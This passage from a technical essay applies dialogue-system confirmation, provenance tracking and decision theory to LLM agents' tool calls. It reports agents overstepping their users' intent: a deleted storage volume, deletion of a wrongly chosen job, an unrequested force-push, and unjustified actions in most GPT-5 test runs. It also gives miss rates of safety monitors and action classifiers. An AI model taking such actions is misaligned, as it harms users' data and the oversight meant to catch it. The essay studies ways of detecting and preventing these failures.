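| The model alone | 31.8% | 27.2% | – |
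| The model first writes out the state, with ten examples | 39.3% | 36.3% | 52.3% |
| A small, separately trained tracker writes the state | 54.9% | 37.2% | 65.4% |
| A controller edits the model's draft | 62.1% | 37.1% | 96.5% |
| A program builds the query from the true state | 98.3% | 42.3% | – |

An explicit state raised task success by about ten points. But a state written by a language model is unreliable, and it introduced errors into nearly half of the drafts that were already correct. The controller did far less damage because it changed only particular slots. It took new values only from what the user had written, and it did not delete a constraint that the user's words still supported.

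A correct record of the user's wishes helped the models tested, but even with almost perfect queries they completed only 42% of the tasks. Dokme and Heck still left the models to choose the service and handle everything after the query, so the remaining failures probably occurred in those steps. Larger models may do better at both.

### Defaults are assumptions that someone wrote down

Besides recording what the user said, the system has to handle what the user left out, and the oldest method is to use a stored default. Goldstein and Roberts's scheduling program NUDGE (1977) relied on defaults to turn vague office requests into the complete, exact constraints that conventional scheduling algorithms needed. It held a hierarchy of frames that described typical activities and people. It used these frames to supply missing details and resolve small inconsistencies, then passed the completed request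 to a conventional scheduler.

Suppose a manager asks for a meeting with Ann next week. The frame for meetings can supply the usual length and room. The frame language behind NUDGE stored a slot's default separately from its actual value, so a program could tell whether the manager had asked for an hour or the frame had supplied it. If the manager asked for half an hour, that value overrode the default.

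Schema-guided systems work much the same way. According to the documentation for Google's dataset, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, the user can override the default of any optional slot, and an empty default means that any value will do. Google's schema for MultiWOZ, also on GitVerse, sets the default for optional hotel slots such as parking to "don't care". A user who says nothing about parking therefore gets the same search as one who says parking doesn't matter.

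Now suppose an agent runs this call:

`delete_backups(host="db-1", older_than_days=30)`

If 30 is the tool's default, a developer can find it and change it in one place, and if it's wrong, it's wrong the same way every time. If the model chose 30 because the user wrote "old", the call looks the same, but the choice isn't written in any file, and the next run may use 14 or 90.

A visible default can still be a bad one, as when a train timetable system assumed callers wanted to travel today. Users also don't read schema files, so they may not learn of a default unless the system tells them.

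Current products mix the two methods. Moveworks' *Optional Slots*, a guide for developers of workplace agents, describes how to let an agent handle an optional slot without asking the user. The agent can infer the value from the conversation, fall back on a predefined default or leave the slot empty. A reviewer can read the default in advance but can't know what the agent will infer. Some newer designs attach a confidence score to each inferred value, which at least marks it as inferred.

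### Recording where each argument came from

*Provenance* is a record of where each argument in a tool call came from: the user, a tool result, a default or the model's own inference. For the request to clean up old backups, it might look like this:

| Argument | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | db-1 | tool result: the only machine with a backup folder |
| Minimum age | 30 days | inference from the word "old" |
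| Copies to keep | 1 | default in the tool schema |

All three arguments have valid values, so the call would pass an ordinary check. The last column shows that the user supplied none of them and that the model invented the one that determines which files are deleted. A harness could stop any deletion that depends on an inferred value and ask the user about that value.

In practice, some values don't fit neatly into these categories. *Multi-domain Dialogue State Tracking as Dynamic Knowledge Graph Enhanced Question Answering* (2019) describes a MultiWOZ conversation where the system recommends a restaurant called Little Seoul and the user replies "yes, please". The people who labeled the data added accepted suggestions like this to the user's record only about half the time. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020) notes that some values carry over from another slot without anyone mentioning them again, as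 when a taxi's destination is the restaurant the user has just booked. An accepted suggestion probably deserves its own category. It is stronger evidence than a guess, but the user may have agreed without noticing every detail.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) implements the idea as a check called ProvenanceGuard. It intercepts a tool call before the harness runs it, but only if the tool can make changes, such as sending money or editing a file. A language model makes the judgments in each of the check's three stages.

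1. *Is this the right tool?* The tool's documented function must fit the step that the agent is trying to carry out. A tool that sends money fails if the user wanted to request money.
2. *Does each value have a source?* If *a* is the set of parameters *p* with their values *v*, and *E* is the evidence in the user's request and earlier tool results, then for every (*p*, *v*) in *a* there must be some *e* in *E* from which *v* can be derived. The match need not be exact. A payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850. The arguments must also suit the step.
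3. *Is this the only supported action?* The model looks for other actions that would also pass the earlier stages, without seeing the one the agent proposed. If it finds more than one candidate, the guard blocks the call. A user who asks an agent to "handle" a payment request might want it to pay or to decline.

The second stage skips parameters that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the body of an email, because their text has no source to trace.

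She and her colleagues tested the guard on two sets of recorded agent runs. For the first, they had GPT-5 attempt tasks from Agent-SafetyBench that lack necessary information, and two of the researchers labeled the results. Of the 182 runs they kept, 148 (81%) contained an action that the request didn't justify. That rate is high for a model from 2025, although the tasks were chosen to provoke such actions. The second set, from WorkBench, had 62 runs in which GPT-4 departed from the expected actions and 326 successful ones.

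The evaluation compared ProvenanceGuard with two single-prompt baselines. One only asked a model whether the action was misaligned, and the other told the model to look for provenance. The table gives averages over 11 models.

| | Simple prompt | Provenance in one prompt | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Bad runs missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
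| Good runs blocked, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs blocked, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Most of the improvement came from asking for evidence, since the single provenance prompt cut missed cases on Agent-SafetyBench by two-thirds. The separate stages then reduced needless interruptions on WorkBench, but they cost about 1.1 cents per case, compared with 0.3 cents for the simple prompt, and took 7.5 seconds with a small local model.

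The figures for blocked good runs on Agent-SafetyBench come from only 34 cases, and She et al. warn against reading much into the lack of a significant difference. The gains also depended on the model. On WorkBench, GPT-5 missed 2% of bad runs with the simple prompt and 7% with the three stages, which could be chance but is not an improvement. Nobody reported results for each stage separately, so the big gain on incomplete requests may come more from searching for rival actions than from tracing the source of each value.

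### What a source can't prove

A value can come from the user and still be wrong. If the user first asked to delete the backups on db-1 and then switched to db-2, "db-1" still appears in the user's words. The system has to record whether a value is current as well as who supplied it, and Dokme and Heck's results suggest that language models can't reliably work that out.

The check for whether a value has a source can also be too lenient. A model might classify "30 days" as following from "old" because the word does support some age limit. The third stage should then show that 14 and 90 days fit equally well, but this again depends on the model's judgment. A program can't test whether one phrase follows from another the way it can test whether a slot is empty.

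The guard also compares each action with the agent's own plan. She and her colleagues acknowledge that a bad plan can make a harmful action look justified. The agent at PocketOS, for example, had decided to delete a storage volume. A call to the right tool with the right volume number would match the step "delete the volume" and could pass the first two stages. The recorded runs in their experiments also didn't include plans, so GPT-5 inferred them afterward.

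Free-form arguments are a bigger gap for agents that work on computers. The second-stage check on values excludes generated text and code. When an agent cleans up backups by running a command, that command could include the choice of files, the age limit and the decision to delete, and the check would skip all three.

Finally, provenance covers only the values in the call. If the company must keep its backups for seven years and nobody has told the agent, neither the call's arguments nor the record will include that rule. The deletion would then be a mistake even if every value came directly from the user.

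## Confirming a value before acting on it

Slot-filling systems tell the user what values they have recorded so that the user can correct any that were misheard or misread before the system acts on them. People check their understanding in much the same way in conversation.

### Grounding

*Grounding* is the process by which people in a conversation establish that they have understood each other. Clark and Schaefer argued in *Contributing to Discourse* (1989) that the speaker presents an utterance and the listener accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. They continue until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose.

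In one of the British conversations studied, a speaker gives the number of a book as "F six two". The listener repeats "F six two", the speaker says "yes", and the listener says thank you and moves on. Each response is weaker evidence than the one before, so the checking eventually ends.

Clark and Schaefer rank five kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The listener keeps paying attention.
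2. The listener makes a relevant next contribution, such as answering the question.
3. The listener acknowledges the utterance, for example with "uh huh".
4. The listener demonstrates understanding, for example with a paraphrase.
5. The listener repeats the speaker's words.

People generally need more evidence of understanding when the message is complicated or the purpose is demanding. A listener may need to repeat a telephone number back, while attention may be enough for a casual remark. Similarly, an agent should need stronger evidence before deleting files than before listing them.

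An answer can also reveal a misunderstanding. In another conversation, one person asks who "evaluates" a property, the other answers that the surveyor does, and the first explains that they meant who decides the selling price. An agent that acts without confirming first reveals its interpretation in the same way, but if the action is a deletion, the user finds out too late to stop it.

### Explicit and implicit confirmation

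Suppose a caller has asked for a flight to San Francisco. The system can respond in four ways:

- **Explicit confirmation** asks the user to approve the value: "You want to fly to San Francisco. Is that right?"
- **Implicit confirmation** repeats the value in the next question: "What day would you like to fly to San Francisco?"
- **No confirmation** just moves on: "What day would you like to leave?"
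- **Rejection** discards what the system heard: "Sorry, I didn't understand that."

Explicit confirmation makes errors easy to correct but adds a turn to the conversation. *Requesting confirmation*, a developer guide from the speech software company Nuance, warns that unnecessary confirmation can double the length of a conversation, and recommends collecting several related values and confirming them together. Implicit confirmation takes almost no extra time, but the user may not notice an error or know how to correct it.

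A common way to choose among the four uses the speech recognizer's confidence score. Jurafsky and Martin describe a scheme with three thresholds, α < β < γ:

| Confidence score *c* | What the system does |
|---|---|
| *c* < α | rejects the utterance |
| α ≤ *c* < β | confirms explicitly |
| β ≤ *c* < γ | confirms implicitly |
| *c* ≥ γ | accepts without confirming |

Developers can derive the thresholds from the costs of different errors, though many have relied on rules of thumb.

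Nuance's guide recommends explicit confirmation before any action the application can't undo, and implicit confirmation only if confidence is high and a mistake would do little harm. The system may therefore ask a caller who says "cancel" to confirm, even if it recognized the word perfectly. The thresholds in the table account for the consequences of a mistake only if the developer sets them separately for each kind of action.

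Developers also have to turn confirmation on. Nuance's *Understanding confidence evaluation* describes a product with a high and a low threshold, which developers can adjust for individual slots. A score between the two triggers a confirmation question only if the developer has changed the default strategy, "Never". With the default, the system accepts the uncertain value.

### Misunderstandings and non-understandings

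The thresholds also determine which kind of error a system makes. *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (Bohus, 2007) distinguishes *misunderstandings*, in which the system arrives at a wrong interpretation, from *non-understandings*, in which it arrives at none. In one example, a user asks a conference room booking system for a room next Thursday. The recognizer returns "Tuesday" with a confidence of 0.68, and the system goes on to ask about the time. The user can't discover the mistake until the system lists the rooms available on Tuesday.

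A non-understanding is easy to detect because the system has detected speech but has no usable result. It can ask the user to repeat or rephrase. In a misunderstanding, the system fills the slot with a wrong value and has no sign of the error.

With a rejection threshold of 0, the system accepts everything it can interpret, including its mistakes. As the threshold rises toward 1, misunderstandings disappear, but the system also rejects more correct interpretations, until it understands nothing.

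A language model can produce a plausible interpretation of almost any request, so LLM agents should have few non-understandings. Most of their failures to understand are therefore likely to be misunderstandings, which are harder to detect.

A dialogue system can keep a doubtful value without trusting it by asking the user to confirm it. In *Flexible Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Management using Concept-Level Confidence Measures of Speech Recognizer Output*, Komatani and Kawahara (2000) measured how much this helped in a Japanese hotel search. Their system scored its confidence in each important word separately, so it could accept one part of a sentence and question another.

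The recognizer produced its ten best guesses at the whole sentence, each with a score *s*ᵢ on a logarithmic scale. The system turned these scores into probabilities, then added up the probabilities of all the guesses that contained a given word:

*p*ᵢ = exp(0.05 *s*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(0.05 *s*ⱼ)

confidence(*w*) = the sum of *p*ᵢ over every guess *i* that contains *w*

When one user asked for hotels with a restaurant, all ten guesses contained "restaurant", so that word scored 1. The guesses also contained three place names that the user had not said, but none of these names scored above 0.33, so the system could reject them and keep "restaurant".

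Komatani and Kawahara tuned their thresholds on 705 utterances from 24 new users. The system accepted words that scored above 0.9, rejected those at or below 0.6 and asked about the rest.

| Strategy | Accepted values that were wrong | Correct values the system failed to record |
|---|---|---|
| Use the recognizer's best guess | 27.6% | 23.9% |
| Accept above 0.9, reject everything else | 14.8% | 31.3% |
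| Also confirm between 0.6 and 0.9 | 14.8% | 25.2% |

Rejection alone nearly halved the share of wrong values but lost more of the correct ones. Confirmation recovered most of those losses. The system needed to ask about only 102 values, of which 53 were wrong. Without the lower threshold, it would have asked about 400, and users would have had to say "no" to the 332 that were wrong.

These results are slightly optimistic, because they assume that the system always interprets the answer to a confirmation question correctly. Komatani and Kawahara also proposed that the system confirm any new value that would overwrite an old one, whatever its confidence score, because users rarely change a value they have already given.

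### How people react to a wrong value

Confirmation works only if users object when the value is wrong and the system recognizes the objection. In *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (2001), Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues studied both steps in 120 telephone conversations with two Dutch train timetable systems. Twenty people each made three inquiries with each system. One system used only explicit confirmation, and the other mainly implicit confirmation.

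The conversations contained 487 exchanges in which the system asked a confirmation question and the caller replied. Krahmer and colleagues analyzed 443 of them and labeled a question as a problem if it contained a recognition error or a wrong default.

| | Explicit, no problem | Explicit, problem | Implicit, no problem | Implicit, problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 211 | 116 | 87 | 29 |
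| Average words in the reply | 1.68 | 3.44 | 3.21 | 7.12 |
| Reply contained "yes" or similar | 92.8% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reply contained "no" or similar | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Caller corrected a value | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Caller repeated a value | 8.5% | 23.9% | 2.4% | 61% |

Callers' replies were roughly twice as long when the system had misunderstood something. After an implicit question, which assumed one value while asking for another, the caller had to correct the error and also answer the question. One caller wanted to go from Eindhoven to Reuver, but the system asked what day they wanted to travel to Winsum. The caller repeated the whole route, and the system then asked about Utrecht.

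Even after an explicit yes-or-no question, only 56.6% of callers' replies to a wrong value contained "no" or an equivalent. Many callers gave the right value instead. A few said "yes" and then corrected part of it, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel". A system that checked only for "no" would miss more than 40% of these errors. The absence of "yes" was a much better sign, identifying 94% of the problems, and 88% of the replies without a "yes" followed a problem.

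Krahmer and colleagues also trained a program to detect problems from a combination of such signs. It was right 97% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing that nothing was wrong. But people had labeled the signs by hand. A later experiment that used only information available to a running system reached 90% accuracy.

Callers reacted similarly to wrong defaults and recognition errors. Both systems set the travel date to today by default, and one treated "8 o'clock" as morning when the caller meant evening. Krahmer and colleagues found no significant difference between the two kinds of problem on any of the signs they measured, but with only 29 problem cases after implicit questions, they could have missed a small one.

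For LLM agents, the most useful result is that confirmation can catch wrong defaults as well as mishearing, provided that the system states the value it filled in. A recognizer's confidence score can't reveal a wrong default, because the caller never said the value and there is nothing to score. If the system reads the value back, the caller can still correct it.

Implicit confirmation can't catch an error that the user accepts. Krahmer and colleagues left 44 pairs out of their main analysis, including those in which callers accepted a wrong result, by accident or on purpose. They put these pairs back when training the program but counted an accepted error as no error, so their figures describe how people object but don't measure how often they fail to. Bohus repeated part of the study with his own data and found that users often let a wrong value stand unless the task depended on correcting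 it, so a user who doesn't object hasn't necessarily agreed.

### How often chat models check

Chat models do much less of this checking than their users do. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared chat-model conversations from WildChat and Bing Chat with MultiWOZ conversations, in which a person plays the assistant. They used GPT-4o-mini to label each turn and checked a sample of the labels by hand.

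| Share of that speaker's turns | Chat models and their users | People in MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User restates a request that failed | 5% | 4% |
| Assistant answers more than the user asked | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues emphasize that users clarified three times as often as the models. That comparison is a little misleading, because users and assistants have different jobs, and human assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns. A more informative difference is that users had to correct a chat model six times as often as they corrected a person.

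The human assistants also asked more follow-up questions, which Shaikh and colleagues define as questions that seek further details and count separately from clarifications. Users of chat models asked about 16 times as many follow-ups as the models did, but users in MultiWOZ asked only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants. Much of this difference may come from the tasks, since a person booking a hotel for someone knows which details to ask for, whereas a request to a chat model can be about anything. The chat models in these logs are also obsolete.

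The models produced many acknowledgments, such as "Sure, I can help you clean up your backups." This reply doesn't show how the model interprets "old" in the request, even though it sounds like evidence of understanding.

Early misunderstandings also tended to lead to more. In WildChat, 12% of conversations began with a turn that signaled a misunderstanding, and after such a turn, the next one also signaled a misunderstanding 30% of the time. Speech systems had a similar pattern. Krahmer and colleagues cite a study in which the recognizer failed 16% of the time after a success and 44% after a failure, probably because people exaggerated their pronunciation after an error. That can't explain the pattern in typed chat.

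### What could replace the confidence score

The threshold scheme needs a score, and a speech recognizer supplies one that reflects how well the words fit the recording. An LLM agent could use several substitutes, but none is quite equivalent.

A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it writes, so a harness could use an argument's probability as a measure of confidence in it. But this probability measures how expected the value is, whether or not the user supplied it. In a call to delete old backups, "30 days" might get a high probability because many backup scripts use that limit. That wouldn't show that the user meant 30 days, though a low probability would still be a reason to ask.

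The harness could also adapt Komatani and Kawahara's method by having the model write the same tool call ten times and counting how often each value appears. If the calls contain limits of 7, 14, 30 and 90 days, the request probably didn't specify the limit. But if all ten contain 30, the model may just be making the same guess each time, so agreement is less informative than disagreement.

Shaikh and colleagues tried a third approach, predicting trouble from the user's message alone. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to forecast whether the user's next message would build on the answer, seek clarification or correct a misunderstanding. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.61, while GPT-4o-mini given a few examples scored 0.51. The task is hard because the forecaster doesn't see the answer the user will react to.

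Even a weak forecast may be useful. Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 real opening messages, some of which call for a question. Standard models correctly handled 96% of the messages that needed no question, but asked the right kind of question for only about 2% of the others. With the forecaster signalling when to ask, a Llama model reached 54% overall accuracy, compared with an average of 23% for the standard models. The gain is probably inflated, because Shaikh and colleagues used similar forecasters to select the benchmark's messages.

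### Approval prompts

Coding agents already have something like explicit confirmation. In its manual mode, Anthropic's Claude Code shows the user a command or file change and waits for approval. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts, and many stop paying close attention over time, a problem it calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

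An experiment in the August article is better evidence that users are careless than a high approval rate, since most commands are probably safe. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who believed they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

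The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a real user. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Still, the drop over longer sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

Prompting before every command is like a phone system confirming every word, and some users respond by switching the prompts off. Slot-filling systems also had the problem of asking too often, and their designers solved it by making them ask selectively.

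Anthropic's alternative, *auto mode*, is closer to the threshold scheme. The agent can read files and edit them within the project without approval. A separate classifier model checks riskier actions such as shell commands. It makes a quick yes-or-no judgment on each one and reasons at greater length only about those it flags. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user for approval.

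The classifier has the same trade-off as Bohus's rejection threshold. Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary tool calls and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The quick judgment alone blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls and missed 6.6% of the bad ones. Adding the second stage reduced the share of ordinary calls blocked to 0.4% but increased the share of bad ones missed to 17%. In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands it checked, far more than the testers did.

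### Approving a command and confirming an assumption

Even a careful user can approve the wrong thing. Suppose an agent responds to "Clean up the old backups" by asking for permission to run this command:

`find /backups -name "*.tar.gz" -mtime +30 -delete`

The command deletes compressed archives in the backups folder that nobody has modified for more than 30 days. A user who can read it learns that the agent has taken "clean up" to mean delete and "old" to mean more than 30 days. But the prompt doesn't show that the 30-day cutoff is a guess, how many files will be deleted, or whether any recent copies will remain.

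To confirm explicitly, the system would ask the user about the assumption itself: "You didn't say how old. Should I delete backups from before last month, and keep the rest?" The user can answer that without knowing what `-mtime` means. A user who clicks "approve" on the command may accept it without noticing the assumption behind it.

The gap is wider when the agent has guessed which object the user meant. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. A prompt that showed only a job number would have helped little, because the user would have needed to remember the right number to spot the mistake.

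Anthropic's classifier makes a related error. In most of the misses its developers examined, it correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

People seem to check plans more carefully than commands. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan describes the intended work in ordinary language, so it is closer to a confirmation of how the agent understood the request. The difference may also have other causes, since plans come up less often and a user may reject a reasonable one just to refine it.

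A plan also has to state the guess. "Clean up the old backups" only repeats the user's words. Repetition is the strongest kind of evidence of understanding on Clark and Schaefer's list, and it works well for a telephone number. It is almost useless for an ambiguous request, because the user can agree to it without learning that "clean up" means delete or that "old" means more than 30 days. A paraphrase that names the age limit, the machine and the number of files lets the user correct a wrong guess.

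## Deciding whether a question is worth its cost

A confirmation that names the agent's assumption lets the user correct it, but it also takes the user's time, and people who see too many questions stop reading them. A system can use decision theory to decide whether to ask. It estimates the expected loss from acting now and from asking first, then takes the option with the smaller loss.

### Two cities and one question

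Suppose a phone system is about to book a flight. It assigns probability 0.7 to the caller having said Boston and 0.3 to Austin. The penalty is 10 for booking the wrong city and 1 for asking a question. Only the ratio of these penalties matters here.

If the system acts now, it books Boston and is wrong 30% of the time, so its expected loss is 0.3 × 10 = 3. If it asks "Boston or Austin?" and always recognizes the answer correctly, its only loss is the penalty of 1 for asking, so it should ask.

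Now suppose the system has a 10% chance of mishearing the answer as the other city. There are four possible outcomes:

| Caller wants | System hears | Probability | Booking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | right |
| Boston | Austin | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | wrong |
| Austin | Austin | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | right |
| Austin | Boston | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | wrong |

The wrong bookings add up to 10%, so the expected loss is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. Asking still beats acting now, but by 1 instead of 2.

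The *value of information* is how much an answer is expected to improve the outcome of the decision that follows it:

value of information = (expected loss of the best action now) − (average expected loss of the best action after each possible answer)

The system should ask when this value is greater than the cost of the question. In the example, the value is 3 if the system always hears correctly and 2 if it mishears 10% of answers.

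A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the system does. If a system will book the cheapest flight regardless, it gains nothing by asking which airline the caller likes. Some simpler methods, including some recent training rewards for language models, instead measure how much an answer reduces uncertainty, so they can favor questions whose answers wouldn't change the action.

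### How sure is sure enough?

Let *p* be the probability of the most likely reading, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong one and *c* the cost of a question. Acting now has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, and asking costs *c* if the answer is reliable. The system should therefore ask when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

The confidence needed to act without asking rises with the harm of a mistake:

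| Loss from a wrong action, if a question costs 1 | Confidence needed to act |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% |

An agent that is 95% sure which folder the user means can list its contents without asking, but shouldn't empty it.

If the system mishears a fraction *e* of answers and there are two readings, one question is worth asking only when *p* < 1 − *e* − *c*/*L*. With 10% misheard, that limit never rises above 90%, however harmful a mistake would be. A reading that is already 95% likely remains the more likely one even if a single answer contradicts it, so that answer shouldn't change the system's choice. Before a very harmful action, the system needs several answers or a more reliable way to get one, such as asking the user to type the name.

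The same reasoning produces the three confidence thresholds that Jurafsky and Martin describe for choosing among rejection, explicit confirmation, implicit confirmation and acceptance. Let *q* = 1 − *p* be the chance that a recorded value is wrong. Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong booking, 2 for getting the caller to give the value again, 1 for an explicit confirmation and 0.2 for an implicit one. Suppose also that explicit confirmation catches every error, while callers miss half of the errors under implicit confirmation.

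| Response | Expected loss | Best when confidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Accept without confirming | 10*q* | above 95% |
| Confirm implicitly | 0.2 + 6*q* | 80% to 95% |
| Confirm explicitly | 1 + 2*q* | 50% to 80% |
| Reject and ask again | 2 | below 50% |

The 6 in the second row is the average of the losses from a missed error (10) and a corrected one (2). Each threshold is the point where two neighboring rows have the same expected loss. If the loss from a wrong booking is 100 instead of 10, explicit confirmation becomes the best choice from 50% to about 98%, and the system should accept a value without confirming only above 99.6%.

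These costs are invented, but a developer can estimate real ones. Bohus estimated the cost of each kind of error from data, then used those costs to optimize the rejection threshold.

### From one question to a whole conversation

After the caller answers, the system has to decide again whether to act or ask. It first updates its probabilities with Bayes' rule. If it hears "Austin":

P(Austin | heard "Austin") = (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79

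Booking Austin now has an expected loss of about 2.1. Asking once more and following the answer has an expected loss of 2.0, so a second question is barely worth asking. If the system recognizes the first answer as "Boston", the probability of Boston rises to about 0.95, the expected loss falls to 0.45, and the system should book Boston.

A system that can keep asking in this way has an expected loss of about 1.9, compared with 2 for a system that always stops after one question. This assumes that mishearings are independent. But speech recognizers fail more often right after a failure, so a second answer reduces the expected loss by less than the calculation suggests.

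A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) extends this calculation to a whole conversation. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, review dialogue systems built this way. For a flight booking, the parts are:

- **States:** what the system can't observe directly, above all the user's goal, such as a flight from Boston to San Francisco on Tuesday.
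- **Actions:** asking for a slot, confirming a value or executing the booking.
- **Transitions:** the probability that the state changes after an action, for example because the user picks another date.
- **Observations:** what the system hears, with the probability of hearing it in each state.
- **Rewards:** a number for each action in each state, such as −1 for a question and −10 for a wrong booking.
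- **A starting belief:** a probability for each state before the conversation begins.
- **A discount factor:** a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less.

The *belief* *b* gives the current probability of every state. If the system takes action *a* and then observes *o*, the new belief in state *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) = *k* · P(*o* | *s*′, *a*) · Σₛ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

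The sum is the probability of *s*′ before the observation, the term before it measures how well *s*′ explains what the system heard, and *k* makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the Austin example, the goal doesn't change, so the sum is the previous probability, 0.3.

A *policy* specifies an action for each belief, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over the rest of the conversation. A system following the best policy may therefore ask a question whose only benefit is to make a later question more useful.

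The belief also makes it easier to recover from errors. An ordinary tracker stores only one value per slot, but a POMDP system keeps the alternatives too, so if the caller objects to Boston, Austin becomes the leading candidate without a special correction routine. According to Young and colleagues, belief in the right city also grows if it keeps appearing among the recognizer's guesses, even if it is never the top guess.

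### What the experiments found

*Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (Paek and Horvitz, 2000) applies expected utility to grounding, the process by which speakers establish that they understand each other. Clark and Schaefer had proposed that speakers need enough evidence of understanding for their current purpose. The paper turns that criterion into a calculation, with utilities that a developer could elicit from users.

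Their system estimated separately whether the user was addressing it, whether it had heard the words and whether it had understood the goal. In one example, a visitor asks a computer receptionist to contact a friend on the third floor. The speech recognizer garbles the request, and the most likely goal, asking for directions, has a probability of only about one half. The system infers that the most likely problem is hearing, so it asks the visitor to repeat the request. In another example, a user keeps correcting a program that controls presentation slides. At first, confirming its guess has the highest expected utility, but after the third turn, troubleshooting has a higher expected utility.

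The system chose what to ask about by looking only one question ahead, a shortcut known as greedy value of information. Paek and Horvitz illustrated both programs with sample interactions but did not report a controlled trial, so their work shows how the calculation can be done but not how much it helps.

In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2002) reported a trial of their telephone system, NJFun, which helped callers find things to do in New Jersey. It had three slots: the activity, the place and the time of day. The researchers used a simpler model than a POMDP, in which the system treats its summary of the conversation as the true state. The summary had 62 possible values, and in 42 of them the system had two sensible options, such as confirming a value or moving on without confirming it. That makes 2⁴², or about 4.4 trillion, possible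 policies.

For training, 54 AT&T employees held 311 conversations in which the system chose randomly between the options. The reward was 1 if the system searched for exactly the right activity, place and time, and −1 otherwise. Singh and colleagues used these conversations to estimate how callers respond to each choice, computed the best policy and tested it in 124 conversations with 21 other employees.

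| | Random choices | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 52% | 64% |
| Tasks completed, each caller's first two | 66% | 55% |
| Tasks completed, each caller's last four | 46% | 69% |

The overall gain narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059). The gain on later tasks was clear, and the drop on the first two could be due to chance. Callers' own ratings didn't change significantly.

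The learned policy mostly confirmed values that had low recognition confidence, much like the threshold scheme. But its threshold varied with the slot and with how well the conversation had gone so far, and a developer would struggle to tune those variations by hand.

Because random choices are easy to beat, Singh and colleagues also estimated how some standard fixed policies would have performed, using the training conversations that happened to follow them. On a scale from −1 to 1, the estimated score was 0.67 for the learned policy, 0.27 for asking open questions and confirming every value, and −0.20 for asking open questions without ever confirming. Each estimate comes from only 11 to 15 conversations, and the learned policy's is too high because the researchers chose that policy using the same data. With new callers it scored 0.27, the same as the estimate for confirming everything.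 The trial is therefore better evidence that never confirming works poorly than that a learned policy beats a simple cautious one.

The POMDP systems that followed added an explicit belief. Young and colleagues credit Williams and Young's 2007 paper, *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes for Spoken Dialog Systems*, with showing that this makes a system much more robust to speech recognition errors. Their review also reproduces a test that averaged each result over 5,000 conversations with a simulated tourist. A conventional system and two versions of a POMDP system did equally well when the simulator introduced few errors. As errors increased, the POMDP version with a handwritten policy did better than the conventional system, and the version with a learned policy did better still.

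A similar pattern appeared in a 2010 contest in which members of the public phoned competing systems for bus times in Pittsburgh. The two POMDP systems succeeded more often than the established handwritten system when the speech recognizer made many errors, but slightly less often when it made few. Different developers built the systems, so belief tracking may not explain the whole difference.

These results carry over only partly to LLM agents. Much of the benefit came from handling misheard speech, and an agent that reads typed text rarely gets the words wrong. When a user types "clean up the old backups", the uncertainty is about how old a backup must be for the user to want it cleaned up. The word "old" fits almost any age limit, so the agent's belief after reading the request will depend mostly on what it assumed beforehand.

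### Why the methods stayed with small frames

Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers applied POMDPs to small slot-filling tasks. In *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world*, Williams (2010) describes the first systems that showed the benefits of POMDPs as "toy" systems. One reason the tasks were small is the number of possible goals. A flight frame with 100 origins, 100 destinations, 365 dates, 24 departure hours and 20 airlines has about 1.75 billion combinations. Young and colleagues report that even a moderately sized system can easily have more than 10 billion states.

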